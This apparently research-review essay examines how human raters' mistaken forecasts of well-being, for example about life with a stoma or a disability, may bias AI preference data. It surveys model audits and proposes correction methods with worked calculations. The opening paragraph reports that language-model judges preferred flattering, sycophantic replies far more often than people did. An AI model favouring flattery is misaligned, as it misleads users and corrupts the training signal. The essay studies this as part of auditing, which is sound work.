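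An audit needs to test trained models as well as the ratings, because an auditor cannot assume that an AI judge will have the same preferences as people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered replies to add traits such as jargon or flattery and compared how often people and models preferred the altered version. Language models acting as judges preferred sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

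### Asking models about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight providers on 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop planning to sell online. They asked each model for the probability of success and, in a separate prompt, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers measured the discrepancy with a score they call Skew:

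Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In the exam scenario, the student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of failing. Its Skew for this scenario was therefore 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Its average Skew over all 60 scenarios was +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with average Skews from +4.2 to +16.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the Skew was zero.

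These labels are misleading because the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it measures only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100. A model that gave every plan a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would be very optimistic, but its Skew would be 0. The paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew would be −15, which counts as pessimistic, although 15% is a hopeful estimate of the risk of failure.

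A positive Skew is better understood as a tendency to overrate the likelihood of whichever outcome the model is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini got its positive score by rating both good and bad outcomes above 50% on average. They report both averages for six models, and four of these, including GPT-5.4, rated failure as more likely than success. Nobody knows the true probabilities in these invented scenarios, so the test can't show whether any model overestimated the chance of success.

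The tendency could still affect advice. A user who asks "How likely am I to cope?" might get a more hopeful answer than one who asks "How likely am I to struggle?", even if their situations are the same.

### The same models before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training, which is all the training that turns a language model into an assistant, including any preference tuning. The table shows six of them.

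| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models, made by Alibaba, and raised that of all four Llama models, made by Meta. The pre-training-stage figures for the larger Llama models, taken before post-training, are less certain because those models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time. Still, the pattern suggests that post-training can change how a model judges probabilities, and that the direction of the change depends on the developer's methods.

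The comparison doesn't show that human ratings caused the change, because post-training combines example replies, automated rewards and preference data, and the researchers did not vary these separately. They suggest Alibaba's rewards stressed truthfulness while Meta's stressed helpfulness, but have not tested this.

The scenarios also concern what will happen, not how anyone will feel. The health scenarios are about whether people will keep up habits such as exercise or regular sleep. Models differed most on these, from +19.9 for GPT-5.4-mini to −10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but we can learn little from them about how a model imagines life with an illness.

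A model's Skew on probability questions also does not predict how it will advise people. In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend taking an action and, separately, not taking it. Six had a negative Skew on these ratings, between −13 and −69, although all seven had a positive Skew when estimating probabilities.

### Models' predictions of life satisfaction

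A better way to look for forecasting errors is to compare models' predictions with people's own reports. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models each person's age, income, health, employment, country and other details, and asked how satisfied that person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, are all now old.

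The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to 80% of the survey data, while the models received no examples.

The models erred in a consistent direction on some characteristics. All four overstated how much less satisfied unemployed people and people in poor health were than others, but they understated how much satisfaction rose with income and with a sense of freedom.

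The models overstated the effect of poor health, much like the healthy people who imagined life on dialysis. They may have learned this error from human writing, which describes illness mostly when it is causing trouble. The survey questioned each person only once, so the study can't show whether the models would misjudge how someone's satisfaction changes over the years after a diagnosis. The researchers also didn't test any model before preference tuning, so raters may not have contributed to the error.

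The models greatly overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America. They also made especially large errors for people who were very dissatisfied with life. A model can therefore overestimate how much illness lowers life satisfaction on average and still fail to recognise that someone is in despair.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing small sums of money would feel. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment had rated them about equally. If the models had learned people's tendency to overestimate the pain of bad events more than the pleasure of good ones, one would expect them to rate losses more strongly.

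The result is weak evidence about serious losses, since the sums ranged from £0.20 to £12 and the models answered as if the money were their own. It also depended on the method. When two of the models rated many outcomes in one prompt, the difference disappeared for one and reversed for the other. A model without any post-training also rated gains more strongly than losses, with an average predicted feeling of +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5 on a scale from −50 to +50. This finding is the most useful for tracing the cause, because an auditor who had tested only finished assistants might have blamed preference tuning.

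### Portrayals of disability

Two audits of how models write about disability seem to contradict each other. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) found that models' replies became more negative when a question mentioned a disability, while *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) found that models made disabled people's lives sound far too cheerful.

Panda and colleagues took 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and wrote nine versions of each that mentioned different kinds of disability. They gave all the questions to 21 models and paired each reply to an original question with the reply to a version that mentioned disability. Depending on the model, the tone was at least 5% worse in the reply to the version that mentioned disability in 50–62% of the pairs. Another language model rated that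 reply's quality, including its accuracy and completeness, at least 5% lower in 23–57% of the pairs.

These percentages show how often the reply about disability was worse, but not by how much, or how often it was better. If the replies differed only by chance, the reply about disability could still be worse in up to half of the pairs. The figures for tone therefore suggest only a modest bias. The researchers also found clear mistakes, which are easier to interpret. Many of the replies they examined from one model about hearing impairments recommended aids for blind people, such as Braille.

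Bombieri and colleagues prompted three models to write social media posts as a person with a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared 1,080 of these posts with about 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit. Software that scores the tone of words classed 96–99.7% of the models' posts as positive, depending on the model, but classed 53% of the real posts as negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression, even when it was writing as someone with depression. The models wrote about pride, community and personal growth, while the real posters wrote more about pain, doctors, work and money.

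The Reddit posts are a poor measure of how disabled people usually feel. People often post in such forums because something has gone wrong, and about a sixth of the posts came from a forum about depression. The models were told to introduce themselves, which calls for a friendlier tone. The comparison shows that the models left out common hardships, but not how much they overstated the average disabled person's well-being.

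The contradiction comes mostly from differences in what the studies compared. Panda and colleagues compared replies about disabled people with replies about people in general. Bombieri and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found that the models used more words linked to sadness, and fewer linked to joy, when writing as a disabled person. Models seem to write cheerfully about almost everyone, but a little less cheerfully about disabled people.

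Bombieri and colleagues think the cheerful tone probably came from training on human feedback, together with safeguards against offensive output. This is plausible, since raters may penalise a bleak description of someone's disability as disrespectful. But the researchers did not compare models before and after such training.

### What is known about the direction of the error

Models exaggerated the effect of poor health when they estimated life satisfaction from a list of facts, but they left out much of the hardship when they wrote as disabled people. The audits therefore do not support a general claim that models are too gloomy or too hopeful about people's lives. An assistant advising the woman with rectal cancer could make both mistakes in one reply, by treating a stoma as a terrible loss when it compares treatments and then assuring her that she will emerge stronger.

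The survey study is the best evidence that models overestimate the harm of illness, because it compared predictions with people's own reports. Tone is a weaker guide, since a reply can be warm or blunt whether its prediction is bleak or hopeful. None of these audits compared what an assistant told people about their future with how they later felt.

How much raters contribute to any of these errors is also unclear, because the text a model is first trained on and other stages of its training can produce them too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that when a model rather than a person judges replies, the model's own emotional habits can enter the preference data and then the next model trained on it.

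### A direct test

No published study appears to have measured errors in predicted well-being in the preference data used to train assistants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a closely related audit, but it concerns how raters feel while they work, not how they expect users to feel later.

*Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) has the closest existing design. Five of the researchers, some of whom had autism, long COVID or impaired vision, examined 900 questions from three tests of common sense. They flagged a question if its official answer became very unlikely for someone with one of these conditions. One question was what a light breakfast before work would avoid. The official answer was a full stomach, but someone with long COVID may be more concerned about indigestion.

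About 15% of the questions were flagged by at least one annotator with the relevant condition. The two annotators who shared a condition rarely flagged the same questions, and their overlap never exceeded 2% of a test for any one condition. In some cases they still agreed more than the other annotators did, especially on autism and long COVID in one of the tests. Five annotators are too few to show how experience affects judgement in general, and the questions had fixed answers rather than competing replies. But the low agreement suggests that a study of preference data would need many raters with each condition.

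Such a study could use stomas as its first case and proceed as follows:

1. Researchers write pairs of replies that contain the same medical facts and are similar in length and confidence, but differ in how they describe later life with a stoma or in which treatment they favour. They add control pairs for which such predictions should not matter, such as two explanations of how to prevent leaks.
2. People who have had a permanent stoma for at least two years and people who have never had one judge the same pairs. The groups are similar in age, sex and education. A third group could consist of physicians, since most of those in the US survey expected significant disability to lower quality of life.
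3. Raters also predict how the patient would rate her life after two years with each treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of them make this prediction before choosing a reply and half afterwards, which shows whether the question itself affects their choice.
4. Researchers compare the predictions with reports from patients in the same situation, who answered the same question two years after treatment.

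For each treatment, the researchers would calculate a signed gap:

gap = average prediction − average report at follow-up

If raters predict 4 and patients report 7, the gap is −3. The sign matters because a gap of +3 would require the opposite correction.

The standard for accuracy is the patients' reports rather than the opinions of raters with a stoma, because those raters could misjudge life after the alternative treatment, much as the dialysis patients seemed to misjudge life with healthy kidneys. The follow-up should also include patients who are doing badly, because leaving them out would make accurate raters look too pessimistic.

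The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Predictions of raters without a stoma | Choices of the two groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low for life with a stoma | Different | Mistaken forecasts may be affecting the ratings |
| Too low for life with a stoma | Similar | The forecasts are wrong but hardly affect the ratings |
| Accurate | Different | The groups have different values or differ in some other way |

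The case for the first explanation would be stronger if, among raters without a stoma, those who predicted the lowest well-being were the most likely to choose the gloomy reply, and if raters with and without a stoma agreed on the control pairs.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose that raters with a stoma choose the reply recommending the operation 60% of the time, and raters without one choose it 50% of the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. If every judgement is independent, the number each group needs is:

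(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The next term measures how much individual choices vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect.

The number of judgements required depends heavily on the size of that difference. In the earlier example, the probability of preferring the operation was 60% with the patients' value and 31% with the imagined one. Detecting a difference that large would take 43 judgements per group, while telling 55% from 50% would take 1,562 per group.

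A study with 385 judgements per group needs 385 people in each if everyone judges one pair. It would be easier to recruit fewer people and have each judge several pairs, but one person's judgements tend to be correlated, which reduces the information they provide, as it does with raters who resemble each other. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between their judgements is r, the researchers must multiply the total by:

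1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,117 judgements, which 56 raters could provide. The true correlation is unknown, so the researchers should first estimate it in a small pilot. They would also need many different pairs, because a result from two or three pairs might reflect the wording of those replies.

Measuring raters' predictions takes fewer people than measuring whether those predictions change their choices. If individual predictions and patients' reports both have a standard deviation of 2 points, 63 raters and 63 patients would be enough to detect a 1-point gap between the two averages. A developer could therefore check fairly cheaply whether its raters are too gloomy about life with a stoma before paying for the larger study. It would have to repeat the work for other conditions, where raters may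 be too optimistic instead.

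## Methods of correcting the ratings and how well they work

A developer can try to correct for mistaken forecasts by improving raters' forecasts before they judge a reply, by choosing different raters, or by adjusting the ratings afterwards. Researchers have tested only one of the methods below, simulated outcomes, in AI training, and their chatbots recommended products, restaurants and courses rather than medical treatments. Psychologists and health economists tested most of the others on people judging illnesses in surveys or interviews. Those tests show how much a method changes people's judgements, but not whether an assistant trained on the changed judgements would give better advice.

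### Reminding raters that people adapt

An adaptation exercise asks people to recall an upsetting event from their lives and consider how their feelings about it changed over time. They then judge a condition they have never had. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tested this exercise in *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), and it raised people's ratings of quality of life with paraplegia.

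Researchers have also tried exercises against focalism, which draw attention to the parts of life that a condition doesn't affect. Walsh (2009), in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, reports that these had little effect, and cites three other studies of illness in which such exercises did not reliably help. This is surprising, because Wilson and Gilbert describe a similar exercise that made football fans' predictions less extreme. Perhaps the exercise helps less with illness because people expect being ill to disrupt even their deadlines and dinner plans, which fans know a lost game won't do.

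Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to compare programmes that would save the lives of different groups of patients. Half of the participants first considered how well they would adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia in particular. They placed a higher value than the other participants did on saving people with paraplegia, relative to saving healthy people. Their values for saving people who already had paraplegia and people who would newly acquire it were also within 2% of each other, while the gap was much larger among the other participants. This suggests that people who don't do the exercise focus heavily on the first shock of a disability.

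However, higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, because people with spinal cord injuries often do have low well-being. The effect also depends on the valuation method. In a 2008 study, the same researchers found that their exercise had no significant effect on time trade-off or standard gamble values for paraplegia, below-knee amputation, severe pain or a colostomy. A developer who wants to correct ratings of advice about stomas therefore has little reason to rely on this exercise.

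McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, suspected that the exercise had been too general, so they used recordings of real patients. They interviewed 200 people in two English towns. Half valued three health states by time trade-off, listened to three people with rheumatoid arthritis, discussed each recording with the interviewer, and valued the same states again. One speaker described needing five minutes to get out of a chair, and another had taken up swimming and swam five mornings a week. The table compares the participants' average values with those of patients from an earlier study.

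| Rheumatoid arthritis | Before the recordings | After the recordings | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

People at first judged 25 years with severe arthritis to be as good as about 6 healthy years. After the recordings, they judged them to be as good as 10 or 11. This closed about two fifths of the gap between their judgments and those of patients. But the recordings also introduced an error by raising the value people gave to life with mild arthritis, which they had already judged correctly.

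The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. The other 100 participants, who heard the recordings before they valued anything, gave severe arthritis an average value of 0.36, only 0.11 above the first group's initial value. A difference of that size could be due to chance. Some people in the first group may have raised their second answers because they could guess what the interviewer hoped for. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues also acknowledge that the recordings, which came from a website that supports patients, may have been too positive.

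The whole interview took 47 minutes on average. That would be too long to repeat for every reply, but a developer could play the recordings once to raters who will then judge many replies about the same condition. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Older people and those in poorer health changed their values less, so the method may work less well on raters from these groups.

Asking raters to imagine the future more vividly does not seem to be enough. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, people who imagined their future in detail gave much the same time trade-off values as a comparison group. However, the exercise was meant to reduce impatience and gave people no new information about living with an illness.

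### Showing raters how other people fared

Raters could also rely on reports from people who have already experienced the event. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with female students before a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photo and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The average gap between predicted and actual enjoyment was half as large for the women who saw the other woman's report, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if someone classed them as an unflattering personality type. Those who knew only how one other student had reacted made errors 63% smaller than those who read descriptions of the types.

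Only 25 women made predictions in the speed-dating experiment, but the second experiment supports the same conclusion. People did not expect the method to work. Three quarters of the women thought the profile would have helped them more.

In both experiments, the people who made the best predictions had no description of the event. Raters of health advice can't avoid seeing a description, because the user's question names the condition and the replies describe it. Walsh tested how people predict when they have both a description and a report. In her first experiment, 591 people, nearly all students, predicted on a scale from 1 to 9 how happy they would be after a year with kidney disease. Some learned that ten people with the disease had reported an average happiness of 6.5.

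People who read only a description of the disease and its treatment predicted 3.83. Those who also saw the patients' average predicted 4.36, only a fifth of the way from 3.83 to that average. Those who saw the average but no description predicted 5.69. Ten patients are too few to give a precise average, but people clearly gave less weight to the patients' reports when they had also read the description.

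Walsh then invented an illness so that nobody could have prior beliefs about it. When the patients' reported average was raised from 3 to 7, predictions rose by 1.90 points among people without a description but by only 0.83 among people with one. Among people without a description, it made little difference whether the average came from 10 patients or 1,000. A developer could spend a lot on a larger follow-up study and find that raters give the result little more weight.

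A false report also shifted people's predictions. When Walsh told people that patients with kidney disease averaged 2.5, those who were also given the description predicted 3.36, while those given only the description predicted 3.83. A developer who shows raters a figure from patients who have just had surgery, or from an unusually ill group, could make the raters' predictions worse.

Because training uses raters' choices, it matters whether outcome data changes their choices as well as their predictions. Dolan and colleagues found that it can. When they described someone in poor health as highly satisfied with life or health, people were more likely to choose a longer life in that state over a shorter one in full health. Describing the person as having low satisfaction with their health made people less likely to choose the longer life, except for extreme pain, where it made no clear difference,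 probably because respondents already assumed that anyone in extreme pain would be dissatisfied.

The rating form for advice about stomas could show how 100 people in the patient's situation rated their lives two years after each treatment, including how many were doing badly. This would take little work once the data exists, but raters would probably still give the data too little weight. Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner (2013), in *Decision-making strategies*, cite a similar problem, in which counselling failed to bring women's exaggerated estimates of their breast cancer risk down to a realistic level.

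AI raters might use such figures more readily, since the models in OptimismBench repeated a probability when the scenario stated one. But repeating a figure is easier than weighing it correctly when choosing between two replies.

### Asking a clearer question

Part of the forecasting error arises because people misunderstand the question, as Levine and colleagues showed with exam grades. Similarly, according to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people asked about living with a condition may respond to the thought of acquiring it. A rating form could avoid this by naming a time and an ordinary situation, as in "How will she feel on a typical day in the third year after the operation?"

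Walsh tested two other changes on 195 students and staff, who predicted the happiness of people with multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease or Crohn's disease. She suspected that people imagine one extreme case, so she asked some participants about "average happiness" instead of "happiness". She also gave a short tutorial on averages and extremes, using ratings of a film. The wording alone made no clear difference. Among people who answered only after the tutorial, those asked about "average happiness" predicted 4.75 out of 9, compared with 4.25 for those asked about "happiness".

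The tutorial may simply have pushed all answers towards the middle of the scale. People who made predictions before and after it raised their average for the three diseases from 4.07 to 4.44, but lowered their average for people like themselves from 7.03 to 6.43. Such a shift would help raters who are too gloomy about an illness, but it would make raters too hopeful about conditions that leave most people miserable.

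Developers could also ask raters to justify their choices. Desmond and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on stereotypes when they expected to defend their judgements. Written reasons would also let developers see which choices rest on a prediction about well-being. However, they may not correct sincere mistakes, because a rater who believes that a stoma ruins a life can easily give that as a reason.

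Rewording the questions is the cheapest of these methods, and developers can test it by giving different versions of the form to similar groups of raters. However, clearer wording cannot give raters knowledge they lack.

### Recruiting raters who have the condition

People who live with a condition know things about it that can't be learned from an exercise. They also seem to judge illnesses in general better than healthy people do. Walsh found that people with chronic conditions made biased forecasts, but less biased than those of healthy people. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) reports that, in the same research, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 out of 9 and expected people with conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy to average 3.9, but those people reported 5.9.

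No published experiment seems to have compared assistants trained on patients' ratings with assistants trained on other people's. The expected benefit is inferred from differences between patients' and outsiders' judgements, and patients can be wrong too. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value states of health, describes how someone with multiple sclerosis who has found everyday frustrations easier to bear because of the disease might assume that it does the same for others. Patients may also misjudge a treatment they never had, so a developer would need raters who had experienced each treatment.

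A small panel can easily miss an important group. Suppose 20% of people with permanent stomas are doing badly. The chance that a random panel of three includes none of them is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten people it is 11%, and with 20 it is about 1%. A real panel would not be random. People who are exhausted or depressed may not apply for rating work, and volunteers from a support group may differ from people who never joined one.

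Raters can also give a single patient's opinion too much weight. If one rater says "I have a stoma and this reply is wrong", others may defer to her, even if her experience was unusual. The developer should collect judgements independently and keep any disagreements in the data, instead of treating one person as representative of everyone with the condition.

Recruiting patients with every illness would be slow and costly, and some may not want a data company to record their diagnosis. Developers could save money by having patients review only the rubrics and outcome descriptions that affect thousands of ratings, while other raters do the routine comparisons.

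### Replacing the prediction with follow-up data

Raters who predict poorly may still have values that a developer wants the assistant to respect. The developer could ask raters separately how much different aspects of life matter and how each treatment would affect those aspects. The developer would then keep the stated values and replace the predictions with patients' reports.

The table gives an invented version for the woman with rectal cancer. "Freedom" means her ability to go out and travel as she likes. The scores for mood and freedom run from 0 to 10 and apply if she is alive after five years.

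| | Operation with stoma | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive | 80% | 70% |
| Mood, raters' prediction | 5 | 8 |
| Mood, patients' reports | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Freedom, raters' prediction | 4 | 8 |
| Freedom, patients' reports | 6 | 8 |

Suppose one rater gives mood a weight of 0.6 and freedom a weight of 0.4. Using the raters' predictions, the scores are:

operation = 0.80 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4) = 3.68

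alternative = 0.70 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 8) = 5.60

With the patients' reports, they become:

operation = 0.80 × (0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 6) = 5.52

alternative = 0.70 × (0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 8) = 5.39

The operation now scores higher under the rater's own values, so the developer would reverse the recorded preference. A second rater makes the same predictions but gives mood a weight of 0.4 and freedom a weight of 0.6. This rater's corrected scores are 5.28 for the operation and 5.46 for the alternative, so the original preference stands. The correction removes the mistake both raters made without changing how much each of them values mood and freedom.

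The developer needs to correct the predictions about both treatments. If the developer replaced only those about the stoma, the first rater's scores would be 5.52 for the operation and 5.60 for the alternative, so the alternative would still wrongly rank higher.

Errors in the follow-up data can also change the result. Suppose the mood of 7.5 after the operation comes from the 80% of patients who answered the survey, and the other 20% would have averaged 5. The true average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.0. The first rater's score for the operation then drops to 5.28, and the alternative again scores higher. When scores are this close, it would be safer to record a tie than to reverse a rater's choice.

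This procedure has not been tried. It resembles Lang and Forré's proposal to reinterpret ratings using a model of the rater's beliefs, except that raters would state those beliefs instead of having them inferred. Raters may not have stable weights for mood and freedom, and may give freedom a high weight only because they think losing it would make the woman miserable. Their prediction would then count a second time, as part of that weight. The calculation also covers only which treatment a reply favours, so raters would have to judge the reply's clarity and kindness separately.

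The main difficulty is getting follow-up data. Hospitals and patient registers already collect reports of well-being for some medical conditions. Most break-ups and job changes have no comparable source, so the developer would have to rely on general surveys or do the follow-up itself.

### Asking users again later

Developers could ask people how they are doing three months or a year after they receive advice, instead of relying on a rater to imagine it. Nearly everyone in Luettgau and colleagues' trial answered again after two to three weeks, but they had joined a study, and ordinary users have less reason to reply.

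People who are very ill, have died, or are angry with the assistant may never answer. A low response rate also means the developer has to contact many more people. To detect a difference in well-being of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions of the advice, with 80% power, the developer needs about 393 answers per version. If one user in ten replies, it has to contact almost 4,000 people per version about the same kind of decision.

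Even complete answers may rest on faulty memory. Coleman describes a study of kidney transplant patients who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year. By their own ratings, it rose by 15. Afterwards, they remembered their lives before the transplant as worse than they had said at the time, which made the improvement look larger. An assistant that had recommended the operation would get too much credit if the developer asked only "How much better is your life now?" The developer would do better to ask patients to rate their quality of life both before and after the operation, and subtract the first rating from the second.

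Follow-up also requires the developer to keep a person's account linked for months to a conversation about cancer or divorce. Asking for consent and storing only the answers needed would reduce the privacy risk, but people who consent may differ from those who don't.

Finally, the developer needs a comparison group, because people who follow advice differ from people who ignore it, and most people's lives change for reasons unrelated to an assistant. For questions such as how to prepare for a job interview, randomly giving users one of two reasonable replies would solve this. It would be unethical to give a cancer patient advice that the developer believed was worse, so for the most serious decisions the evidence will have to come from medical studies.

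### Simulating the outcome

Showing raters a simulated outcome avoids the wait for the real one, but the simulation can contain the same mistakes as raters' own predictions. For example, a model that exaggerates how much poor health lowers life satisfaction would show raters too many unhappy patients. Raters might then trust their pessimistic predictions more, because they would believe they had seen the result.

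A better simulator would take its outcomes from follow-up data and use the language model only to describe them. If 60% of patients reported a good life after an operation, 30% a middling one and 10% a poor one, raters would see simulated outcomes in the same proportions. Researchers would still have to check the descriptions against patients' accounts, since a model could turn a middling life into a tragedy or an inspiring recovery.

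Simulating outcomes costs much less than following real users, and developers can simulate as many as they like. But simulating more patients adds no evidence if they all come from the same mistaken model.

### The risk of correcting too far

Most of these methods aim to make people more hopeful about illness, and they could easily make them too hopeful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exercise raises every prediction by 2 points out of 10. If raters expect people with a stoma to rate their lives at 5 on average and the true average is 7.5, the exercise reduces the error from 2.5 points to 0.5. But if they expect people with severe depression to average 4 and the true average is 3, the exercise increases the error from 1 point to 3.

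People's predictions about different conditions seem to need different corrections. Coleman cites research in which people expected others to adapt to depression more readily than to paraplegia, though the reverse is more likely. In another study, people with chronic pain were less satisfied with life than people with severe physical impairments. An assistant that tells someone with chronic pain that "most people get used to it" may therefore offer false comfort and discourage them from seeking treatment.

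Oswald and Powdthavee found that even people with physical disabilities often adapt only partially. Adaptation also varies between individuals. *Personality Prior to Disability Determines Adaptation* used data on 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled over four years, and found that the speed and extent of recovery were linked to personality before the disability. Even an accurate average could therefore mislead someone asking about their own future.

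Correcting excessive optimism can similarly make people too pessimistic. Desmond and colleagues warn health workers who try to correct patients' optimism about their own risks not to make the patients so pessimistic that they become depressed.

Preference tuning could spread an excessive correction to conditions other than the one it was meant for. If the more hopeful reply is preferred in most of the corrected data, a reward model may learn to favour reassurance in general. The data should include cases in which the hopeful reply is wrong, such as one that promises a patient with chronic pain that they will soon barely notice it. Developers should also test the tuned assistant on conditions that were not in the corrected data and to which many people adapt poorly.

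### What a developer could do now

A developer doesn't have to wait for a perfect method, but the evidence favours starting with a few conditions for which good follow-up data exists:

1. Ask current raters to predict patients' well-being at a stated time and compare their answers with patients' reports. If there is no gap, leave the ratings alone.
2. Where there is a gap, rewrite the rubrics first. A criterion based on a physician's expectation, such as "warns that this operation will permanently lower quality of life", could become "describes the range of outcomes that patients report after two years". People who have had each treatment should check the wording.
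3. Give half of the raters the outcome data and a clearer question, and give the other half the existing form. If their choices differ, find out whether the change brings them closer to what informed patients would choose or only makes them more hopeful.
4. Train two versions of the assistant that differ only in these ratings. Compare what they tell users about the future with patients' reports, including for depression, chronic pain and severe disability.
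5. Invite users to join a follow-up study, and ask about their well-being before and after the decision.

The first three steps need no new training method, and a developer that already employs physicians and paid annotators could begin them at once. The fourth would provide the first direct evidence that correcting raters' forecasts changes what an assistant tells people. Reversing recorded preferences by formula should wait for that evidence, because a mistake in the follow-up data would affect every rating.
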